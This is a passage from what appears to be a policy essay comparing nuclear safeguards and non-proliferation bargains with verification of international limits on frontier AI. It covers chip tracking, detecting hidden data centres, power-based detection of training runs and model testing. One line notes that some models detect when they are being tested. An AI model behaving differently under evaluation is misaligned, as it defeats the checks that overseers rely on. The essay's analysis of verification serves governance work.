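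The Indian government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied that it had broken its promise. The claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not joined, included an article on peaceful explosions. Canada rejected the explanation and ended its nuclear cooperation with India. India had capable scientists and its own uranium, so it could probably have built a suitable reactor eventually, but the Canadian reactor saved it time and money.

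India's test led several suppliers to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agree to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1977 the IAEA also stopped helping countries with either. But the agency's review of its remaining projects was still weak, according to Brown and Kaplow. Safeguards officials did not routinely see proposals in advance until about 2005. One retired official recalled marking several projects as risky and finding that his colleagues had no procedure for handling objections, because nobody had ever raised one before.

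### How often help leads to weapons

India's case shows that leakage can happen, but not how common it is. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tried to measure this using 2,470 cases of civilian nuclear assistance, nearly all of them agreements between two governments. Countries that had signed more of these agreements, not counting those on nuclear safety, were later more likely to seek nuclear weapons and more likely to acquire them.

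Fuhrmann argues that reactors and trained scientists make a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed, so a government that feels threatened is quicker to start one. He found the effect even for help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. In a second article that year, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, he found little sign that worries about proliferation had guided suppliers, who often gave help for other reasons, such as strengthening an alliance.

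The political scientist Matthew Kroenig attributes the danger to a much smaller group of transfers, which he calls sensitive assistance. These include helping a state make a weapon, supplying it with large amounts of fissile material, and helping it build enrichment or reprocessing plants. He identified only six suppliers and twelve recipients. In one clear case, France secretly helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant, starting in the late 1950s.

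Fuhrmann's article drew several replies in the same journal, including *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig's research suggests one reason for caution about Fuhrmann's result. If countries that receive sensitive help also tend to sign many ordinary agreements, the effect attributed to the agreements may come from the sensitive help. Hymans (2011) doubts that civilian cooperation reliably improves a country's technical ability at all. Drawing on the history of Yugoslavia, he argues that such cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" the growth of a developing country's weapons capacity.

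Brown and Kaplow studied aid from the IAEA rather than agreements between governments. They counted the agency's projects each country took part in each year from 1972 to 2000, and separated out those on reactors and on preparing nuclear fuel, from uranium prospecting onwards. The average country had 0.7 of these fuel-cycle projects and a 0.14% chance of having a weapons programme in a given year. For an otherwise similar country with 4.1 projects, the chance was 0.75%, about five times as high. For a country like Iran in 2000, the same increase in projects raised the chance by 12 percentage points.

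These figures account for a country's rivals, wealth and general interest in nuclear technology. They do not show whether the aid or the desire for a bomb came first, because a government that already wants a bomb has reason to ask for help with uranium. Brown and Kaplow think that aid encourages weapons programmes and that governments that want weapons also seek aid. Countries that began weapons programmes tended to have more fuel-cycle projects three years beforehand, which suggests that the aid contributed, but the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Those governments might also have been planning a bomb for more than three years.

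Miller (2017) asked in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* whether countries with power reactors are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. He lists 28 countries that ran or began building power reactors between 1945 and 2009 without pursuing nuclear weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued them from 1954 onwards, only five had started an energy programme first. Of those five, only Argentina had a power reactor running by then, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

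In Miller's raw data for 1954 to 2000, a country with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20% for other countries. After Miller controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, an energy programme raised the odds by about 40%, but this effect was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine main models, the estimated effect of an energy programme was negative.

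Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. His percentages imply about 15 new weapons programmes in more than 6,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), and only about four of those began in countries with an energy programme. Removing Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began, considerably weakens the raw difference between countries with and without energy programmes. The results for acquiring a bomb also depend on how a single country is classified. Among countries that sought a bomb, four of nine with an energy programme succeeded (44%), compared with three of eight without one (38%), but if North Korea is counted as having had an energy programme, the rates become 50% and 29%.

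| Study | Help counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Most civilian nuclear agreements | Seeking and acquiring weapons both more likely |
| Kroenig | Fissile material, enrichment, reprocessing, weapon design | Acquiring weapons more likely |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA projects on reactors and fuel | Weapons programme about five times as likely at 4.1 projects as at 0.7 |
| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction | No clear effect on seeking or acquiring weapons |

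Much of the disagreement between Fuhrmann and Miller probably comes from what they counted. More than 20 countries signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Fuhrmann counts these countries as recipients of help, while Miller counts them as having no energy programme. Fuhrmann also had in mind help like the research reactor Canada supplied to India, but Miller deliberately excludes research reactors. Miller's result is therefore reassuring about selling power stations but has little bearing on the deal that contributed to India's bomb.

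The findings are compatible if nuclear skills and fuel technology shorten the route to a bomb, while a power station running on imported fuel adds little to those skills or that technology and also restrains its owner. According to Miller, an energy programme does this by giving foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors something to watch and by giving its owner more to lose from sanctions. In 1983 the CIA, which did look for this kind of programme, found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that Iraq's chances of a bomb by the 1990s depended on getting a large foreign reactor. Iraq was in fact secretly acquiring enrichment technology, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work.

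The restraints also depend on rules that suppliers adopted. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, which the 1968 treaty had not required for buyers outside it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same requirement in 1992. Miller's finding is therefore a poor argument for relaxing controls, because the controls may be why energy programmes have been fairly safe.

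A better test would compare all these kinds of help in the same countries and years. Brown and Kaplow come closest. When they included Kroenig's sensitive transfers and agreements between governments alongside the IAEA's projects, neither the transfers nor the agreements had a significant effect. But their data begin in 1972, after some of the most important transfers. Weapons programmes are so rare that statistics may never settle the question, and the engineering is probably a better guide. Help with enrichment, reprocessing or finding uranium that nobody will inspect brings a country closer to a bomb than electricity does.

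### Fuel banks

Fuel banks are meant to let countries generate nuclear power without enriching uranium themselves. A country with a power reactor usually needs low-enriched uranium. If it fears that foreign suppliers will cut it off, it has a civilian reason to build an enrichment plant, which could also make material for a bomb. A bank keeps low-enriched uranium in reserve for countries that lose their normal supply for political reasons, so that they have less need for such a plant.

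Russia opened a reserve at Angarsk in Siberia in December 2010. That month the IAEA's board approved a second reserve, which the agency would own. Kazakhstan inaugurated the storage building for it in August 2017.

A fuel bank separates the benefit from the danger well, but not completely. Making reactor fuel takes most of the enrichment work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium, so the bank's uranium would give a head start to a country with a hidden enrichment plant, though very little help to a country without one. A country with a reprocessing plant could also extract plutonium from the spent fuel, unless the supplier took that fuel back.

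Fuel banks have had more trouble attracting customers. Many developing countries suspect that the banks serve suppliers' commercial interests, or fear that accepting the fuel would require giving up their right to enrich uranium. Iran's experience gave them some reason to worry. After the 1979 revolution, Germany stopped work on the Bushehr power reactor, the United States cut off fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and France did not deliver uranium that Iran considered its own. But Brown and Kaplow note that a blocked fuel supply has never interrupted nuclear power generation, so most countries may not place a high value on the insurance a fuel bank offers.

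A fuel bank is also not a conditional exchange if countries can use it and still build enrichment plants. Mohamed ElBaradei, who promoted the idea as head of the IAEA, thought that no country should have to give up its rights. The United States has asked for more in a few nuclear trade agreements. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* discusses this "Gold Standard", under which the recipient promises not to make nuclear fuel at all. The United Arab Emirates agreed to it in 2009, and Taiwan did so later. Both relied heavily on American protection, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a more independent country would accept.

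### Where AI differs from nuclear technology

Separating the benefit from the danger was difficult for nuclear technology but possible, because a government could have a reactor without the plants that make bomb material. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two properties of a dual-use technology affect whether countries can agree to limit it. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. The second is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

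If observers cannot tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, verifying a limit requires closer inspection. If the technology is also highly integrated, closer inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect agreements there to fail.

They tested the theory on 24 military technologies. Long-range missiles became easier to control when they became easier to recognise. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets stood on large, well-known launch pads, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspections. Satellites became harder to control as they became more versatile and more widely used,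 and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe classify nuclear technology as not highly integrated, but with military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish. A 1963 American intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route to a bomb as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". But nuclear plants mostly stand apart from the rest of the economy, so inspectors who visit them learn little about tanks or car factories. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspections to steal nuclear technology, but did not mention any risk to their other industries or forces.

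Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect military and civilian AI systems to look alike from the outside, with any sign of a system's purpose hidden in its code. They also expect armies and businesses to use AI for so many things that governments will resist letting rivals examine it. They suggest regulating what countries do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that other countries could then respond only after the damage was done.

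This is a strong argument against trying to ban military AI while leaving civilian AI alone. It is weaker against a limit on very large training runs, because an inspector would need to know how large a run was but not whether it had a military purpose. The theory also has less direct evidence for AI than for missiles. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve its performance, such as the microprocessor. They explain that countries have often had little reason to limit such technologies, so including them would have made the theory look more successful than it deserved. The same rule would exclude AI chips and many AI models.

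A technology's place in this scheme can change, as the missiles and satellites show. AI would become easier to sort if, for example, companies ran their finished models on chips poorly suited to training new ones. But AI is also spreading through armies and economies, which moves it further into the dead zone.

### Which AI benefits leak most

An agreement may forbid a country to train frontier models, to possess models with certain dangerous capabilities, or both. The same AI benefit can help a country do one of these much more than the other, so how much it spreads the danger depends on the limit. The grades below are rough judgements about a recipient that starts some way behind the frontier.

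| Benefit | Help with training a frontier model | Help with getting a dangerous model | What the offerer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Some, if chips are on sale | Little | Future payments |
| Finished applications | Very little | Very little | Updates, or the whole service if it runs remotely |
| Remote access to a model | Some | Some, while access lasts | All further use |
| Chips | A great deal | A great deal, given time or a copied model | Future shipments and repairs |
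| Open weights | Some | Everything the released model can do | Nothing |

Cash given for a harmless purpose can still help fund AI development, because a government that receives $100 million for clinics can move $100 million of its own from clinics to a data centre. This risk is small if the recipient cannot buy advanced chips and larger if it can. A party offering benefits is therefore in a better position to give cash if it controls chip exports.

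Finished applications probably spread dangerous capabilities the least. A hospital program that reads X-rays can help patients but is nearly useless for building a frontier model, unless it is a general model that the developer has labeled as medical and that will still answer other questions. But a recipient may not accept a collection of narrow tools in return for giving up a general model that could do everything those tools do.

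With remote access, the model's weights stay in the provider's data centre, much as enrichment stays abroad when a country imports its reactor fuel. Some capability still spreads. A user can collect many of the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, and engineers can ask the model for help with their own AI research. They keep what they have learned after the provider cuts off their access.

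Chips are more like a general-purpose factory than like fuel, because the same chips can do both permitted and prohibited work. Suppose a recipient has 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. They would reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose for approved training runs, in about 28 hours at full speed, or roughly three days at 40% of full speed. A national data centre of that size could serve schools and hospitals for nearly the whole year and still break the limit in the few days left. With 100 such chips, the same run would take almost four months at full speed, so small shipments leave the offerer much more time to notice. Renting the recipient time on chips abroad would leave even more time, because the owner could stop the run.

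Open weights do more than the other benefits to put the technology itself in the recipient's hands, because the recipient gets a finished model that it can copy, train further and strip of safety restrictions. This may not matter for a weak model, and many weak models are already free to download. For a model that could help someone design a pathogen, releasing the weights would be closer to handing over a bomb than to supplying a reactor. Weights help less with training the next frontier model, because the recipient would still need chips.

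### The missing weapons-grade line

A nuclear supplier could offer reactor fuel and withhold weapon-grade uranium. In a series of posts on Atoms for Peace, Hatz and a co-author argue that a similar bargain would be hard to make for AI because AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent. Nobody can identify a part of a model that peaceful users never need.

The commentators in AI Frontiers argue more broadly that the nuclear model does not suit AI at all. They note that nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry, most of them far from weapons. They accept that AI might help people build weapons of mass destruction, but they say that having more physics PhDs does too, and that governments do not regulate degrees as they regulate arms.

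The comparison with degrees is useful but only partly supports their conclusion. Fuhrmann's results suggest that training nuclear scientists carries some risk. Governments can accept that risk because a physicist who wants to build a bomb still needs fissile material, which is scarce and which suppliers monitor. Some dangerous uses of AI have a similar later step, since a person with instructions for a pathogen still has to make it. Other uses have no such step, such as breaking into computer networks, where a capable model needs little more than a computer and a connection.

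They also argue that free models released soon after the leading ones may be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. If so, withholding the best chips would do little to prevent misuse, and access to them would be worth little in a bargain. This argument is persuasive for dangers that freely available models already pose, but less so for dangers that would appear first in the leading models, which an exchange might at least delay. The commentators would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for the safe use of a technology that nearly every country has.

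The line between civilian and military nuclear technology was also less sharp than this argument suggests, as Röhrlich points out, and Miller notes that even ordinary power reactors can produce plutonium usable in a bomb. Governments still set thresholds that were good enough for deciding when to inspect or refuse a sale. AI may need similar thresholds, though its regulators would have much less physics to base them on.

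Hatz and a co-author suggest basing restrictions on what a model can do. Under an "if-then commitment", developers may continue as they like until tests reveal a capability that the parties have agreed in advance to treat as dangerous, at which point developers must apply the agreed restrictions. One trigger might be the ability to guide someone without training through making a dangerous virus. An ordinary model for translation or accounting would fall far short of this, so most users would not notice the limit.

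An offerer could also use the same tests to decide which models to share, giving the recipient full access to models that stayed well below the trigger and remote, filtered access to stronger ones. This would create some of the separation between benefit and danger that AI naturally lacks. It would also address the danger directly, unlike a limit on FLOP.

The tests have weaknesses that a uranium measurement does not. It is easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one, because a better prompt or tool may bring out something the testers missed. A developer with a contract at stake also has little reason to look hard for dangerous capabilities. And the result can go out of date, since users may discover two years later that a shared model can do something dangerous. If the offerer has released the weights, it is then too late to withdraw the model.

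## Checking compliance in nuclear technology and in AI

Under the verification premise, an offerer that supplies chips, models or reactors must be able to detect a breach early enough to respond, using checks the recipient can tolerate. The IAEA has done this for nuclear material for more than sixty years. Nobody has yet done it for AI under an international agreement, and some of the necessary tools exist only in laboratories.

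### How nuclear safeguards work

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement begins by declaring to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has, in what form and where. It also gives the IAEA the design of each plant, and inspectors compare the design with the building.

A nuclear plant's operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material, much as a bank does of its money. About once a year, the operator measures all the material on the site. The opening stock plus deliveries, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock, and any gap counts as material unaccounted for. Fuel rods are easy to count, so even one missing rod is suspicious. But a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel handles liquids and powders, and every measurement of them has some error. If it processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the accounts could be out by 80 kg without anyone having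 taken any.

That is ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, after allowing for losses in processing. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. For plutonium in spent fuel, which takes longer to turn into a weapon, the target is three months.

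Inspectors cannot meet these targets in a large plant with accounts alone, so they also put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas. If a seal is broken or a recording has a gap, they should measure the contents again, though neither proves theft. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA uses more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and monitors over 700 declared facilities.

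During inspections, the agency's staff count items, check the seals and take samples of material for analysis. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory can pick out tiny particles of uranium from a cloth and measure their enrichment. A plant that had declared enrichment to 4% would therefore have trouble hiding enrichment to 60%.

Before 1991, this system had little chance of finding a plant that a state had not declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the fuel for its research reactors without finding any missing. The nuclear accounts were accurate but covered only what Iraq had declared, so inspectors missed its secret enrichment programme. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that Iraq also hid the programme's extent from the United States. Inspectors uncovered much of it after the Gulf War, but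 Iraq concealed some parts until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

The IAEA responded by adding the cloth samples to its routine inspections and, in 1997, approving a model for a voluntary Additional Protocol. States that accept the protocol report more of their nuclear activities, including some that involve no nuclear material, and give inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work. Inspectors still need a reason to visit one building rather than another, and that often comes from satellite images or a government's spies.

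### Why more inspection can prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman explain why governments often refuse the wider access that could expose a hidden plant. Inspectors who look for banned weapons may also learn where a state's defences are weak, and a rival can use that knowledge in a war. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough that the inspected state would not gain by cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

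Coe and Vaynman put this into a model of two states, one of which might secretly arm. Let p be the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and m the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that the other side could offer for compliance, G is the gain from becoming armed rather than facing punishment, and c is the cost of one period's effort. As in the earlier worked example, d is the weight on the next period. Cheating does not pay if

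d·[p + m(1−p)]·S ≥ d·p·G − c

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With the invented values d = 0.9, S = 20, G = 50 and c = 1, monitors need to catch the secret effort about 10% of the time if it has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, and 56% of the time if it has a 30% chance. So a state with experienced scientists, which could finish quickly, needs much closer monitoring than a beginner.

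The security requirement limits how high m can go. If inspections never revealed anything else of military value, the two sides could keep adding inspectors until the agreement worked, however tempting it was to cheat. On this account, states can make agreements with rivals they deeply distrust, provided that inspections do not reveal too much else of military value.

Nuclear safeguards focus on nuclear material partly because its production is easier to inspect than bomb assembly. Enrichment plants and reactors are few, large and slow, and inspectors can visit them without seeing much else. A ban on assembling bombs from freely available material would require inspectors to search many military bases for small-scale work that resembles ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman see the same reasoning in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors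 and centrifuge plants but not of military bases.

Their most detailed case is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. Yet it obstructed inspectors, mainly at Saddam's palaces and at sites belonging to the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspectors' request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

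Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would otherwise have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. This is slightly overstated, because they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspectors would have prevented that too.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so countries could use spies and newspapers to check the limits without inspectors. Aircraft factories could quickly switch from civilian planes to bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track of what they built. Such inspections were feasible, since the Allies had already carried them out in Germany, which had lost the war and could not refuse. But Britain opposed them, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had found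 out, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly agreed on limits they could check from outside. An attempt to limit missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks that ended in 1972 succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to missiles having become easier to tell from space rockets. The two explanations are compatible, because satellites can help check a limit on missiles only if missiles look different from space rockets.

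Changing the proposed inspections can rescue an agreement, as it did in the negotiations over intermediate-range missiles. Those missiles sat on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. It later proposed access to a single production site and a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

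Other scholars blame the rarity of arms control on domestic politics or on leaders who expect to win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that expects to win should prefer to get the same result more cheaply by agreement. They add that hawks would have less to object to if inspections could be both adequate and safe. This is a good reply for governments that calculate carefully, but some leaders may simply enjoy being ahead.

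AI looks like a difficult case under this theory. A data centre may contain a company's model weights, its customers' private data and military work, and inspectors who checked its training runs might see all of these. An impartial agency that reported only whether a state had complied would help, but the state would have to trust the agency to keep out spies, and Iraq had good reason not to trust its inspectors on this. A tool like the missile sensor, which let inspectors check one fact and revealed little else, would also help with AI.

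### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would have to check that declared chips are doing what their owner claims and that nobody is using undeclared ones. The IAEA failed at the nuclear equivalent of the second task before 1991, when Iraq hid undeclared nuclear work from it.

New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, suggest following each one from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data centre. Few places would need watching, because TSMC and ASML dominate their stages of production and only three firms make the specialised memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. Manufacturers already keep sales records, but no international body collects them. China's emerging chip industry would also need monitoring,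 which Beijing would have to allow.

Chips that are already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify many of these owners but still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. One percent of those would be 10,000 chips, the number in the earlier example of a data centre that could break the limit in a few days.

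Knowing who owns the chips is also not enough to locate them. Epoch had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking just for the largest sites. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Governments would also have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. With such a register, inspectors could count chips somewhat as they count fuel rods. Chips might one day be able to transmit proof of their location and activity, but Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably get around the current methods.

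To find unregistered chips, inspectors could look for signs of a data centre's heat and power use. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which would look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks much like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

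Electricity records help to find data centres, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also use steady power day and night. The number of sites to check also grows quickly when smaller data centres are included. By one estimate from 2023, between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world used more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 used more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly what 100 H100 chips need.

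The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study. Intelligence agencies can probably find smaller sites, but nobody in the study was trying to hide one. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not completely rule out a concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. A much smaller site could break the draft agreement, since 1,000 H100s in an ordinary-looking building, running at 40% of full speed, would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

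### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to determine whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one, which is called inference. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Security features inside the chips could record their activity. Devices on the network cables could examine the data that passes between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job on computers they trust and check whether the results match.

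Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified. But they warn that until researchers make substantial progress, chip owners will probably be able to get around the devices for checking compliance, whether those are on the chips or separate from them. Some existing chips are also too insecure to rely on and might need replacing. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip features able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress more than a year later.

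Power measurements have since produced promising results. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers attached a probe to one Nvidia H200 chip and took 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was especially easy to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights. The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For each test, they strengthened the detector only against other disguises, and it still detected training at least 99% of the time for three of the four.

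A real data centre has thousands of chips, so even a small error rate could produce many false alarms. If 3% of readings were false alarms, one reading a day from each of 10,000 chips would produce 300 false alarms daily. Inspectors could reduce that number by taking several readings before acting. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studied a method that might suit larger sites. It showed that a power meter outside the chips could detect training in which many chips update the same model in step, even when that training was hidden among work declared as inference. Both papers appeared in autumn 2026, so other researchers have had little time to try to defeat the methods.

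A power meter is attractive for the same reason as the missile sensor. It can show whether a chip is training a model without giving an inspector the model or its data. But the owner would have to let someone install the meter and make sure nobody tampered with it.

Checking how people use an existing model would be harder. Companies already scan their customers' requests for signs of misuse, such as work on biological weapons, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company scans everything. A limit on training avoids most of this problem as long as existing models are not dangerous.

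Until the technical tools are ready, the draft agreement would rely on inspectors inside data centres. Its governing body could also require slow network connections between chips, which would allow inference but hinder training with 2025 methods. If no measure provided enough assurance, owners would have to switch off the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the most reliable last resort. In a conditional exchange, however, a shutdown would also take away the benefit the recipient had received for its restraint.

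### Staff interviews and model tests

Some ways of checking compliance depend on people, so governments could use them immediately. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so interviewers could talk to a large share of them. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Whistleblowers can also expose projects that satellites miss. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests copying an American financial programme that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

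Nobody knows how well relying on staff to reveal secret work would function in a country that punishes disclosure severely. Researchers may be loyal to a secret project, and scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening staff. Automation could make the problem worse, because a secret laboratory that used AI for most of its research would employ fewer people who might talk.

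Independent testers could also examine finished models. If a country had agreed to stop improving its AI and its new model was much more capable than the last, inspectors would have a reason to investigate. But testers cannot examine a model they do not know about, and some models now detect when they are being tested. Scher therefore treats test results as grounds for further investigation, not as proof.

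| What inspectors would examine | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Company records exist; no international tracking | Chips already sold; production outside the agreement |
| Large data centres | Satellite images work above about 10 megawatts | Small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Power use of individual chips | Laboratory research | Needs trusted equipment on site |
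| Chip records and network traffic | Research | Tampering; some chips may need replacing |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Loyalty, fear and automated research |
| Tests of finished models | Usable now, but imprecise | Secret models and models that recognise tests |

### Compute thresholds and better algorithms

All these methods work better against large projects than small ones, so it matters how much compute a dangerous model requires. The draft agreement would limit the training of new models to 10^24 FLOP. It would limit further training of a finished model, and all new training of models that existed before the agreement, to 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it started.

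Scher and colleagues chose these numbers to fit the limit on unmonitored chips. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten list more permissive proposals, including one that would ban training above 10^25 FLOP and two that would ban it above 10^27. The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

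The amount also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite research that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's full speed. One chip would perform about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a run at the limit would need about 3,200 chips to finish in that time. The table shows how many chips would achieve the same result in later years if algorithms improved threefold each year, or sixfold, a faster rate assumed for comparison.

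| Years from now | Chips needed at threefold improvement | Chips needed at sixfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1,070 | 540 |
| 2 | 360 | 90 |
| 3 | 120 | 15 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 or 3 |

Even the first run would draw only about 3 megawatts, below the level at which the satellite search worked reliably. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the chips needed would fit in a single container after two years. After three, they would fall below the draft agreement's limit of 16 chips and need no monitoring. At the threefold rate, falling below that limit would take nearly five years. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. Spreading the original run over a year would reduce the number of chips needed from 3,200 to about 800.

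The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg is approximate, since skilled designers can use less, but physics limits how much less. If the amount fell threefold each year, 8 kg would become 0.9 kg after two years and 0.1 kg after four, and inspectors would have to measure material far more precisely to provide the same assurance.

The threefold rate is an average of past progress and may not continue. A single invention can produce several years' worth of improvement at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. But some of the most important improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so a small, hidden project might not get the full benefit. A capability that is dangerous today may also be less dangerous in four years if others have built defences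 against it.

### Lower thresholds and limits on research

An agreement could respond by lowering its thresholds. Under the draft, the head of its technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. A longer change would need approval from both the United States and China. Lower thresholds would keep the rules up to date, but each reduction would bring more buildings under inspection. Estimates of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts are roughly comparable to the 700 or so nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors. A threshold of 0.1 megawatts would cover at least 14 times as many sites as the IAEA does, and many would belong to organisations with no involvement in frontier AI.

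Governments could instead slow the improvement by restricting research. The draft would restrict work on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites, but would allow research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. Scher guesses that making the most dangerous research illegal could cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its former pace, the 3,200 chips in the example would fall to about 2,600 after two years instead of 360. But Scher calls the guess speculative, and a small number of talented researchers might make a disproportionate share of the progress.

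Restrictions on research are also much harder to verify than limits on training runs. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s. No known method could find every cluster that small. Researchers usually need more chips to confirm that an idea works at scale, which gives inspectors another chance to detect their work. Inspectors could also check the code of training runs on monitored chips for undeclared methods. That would make it harder for a secret laboratory to use its discoveries in a large data centre, though the laboratory could still use them on its own chips.

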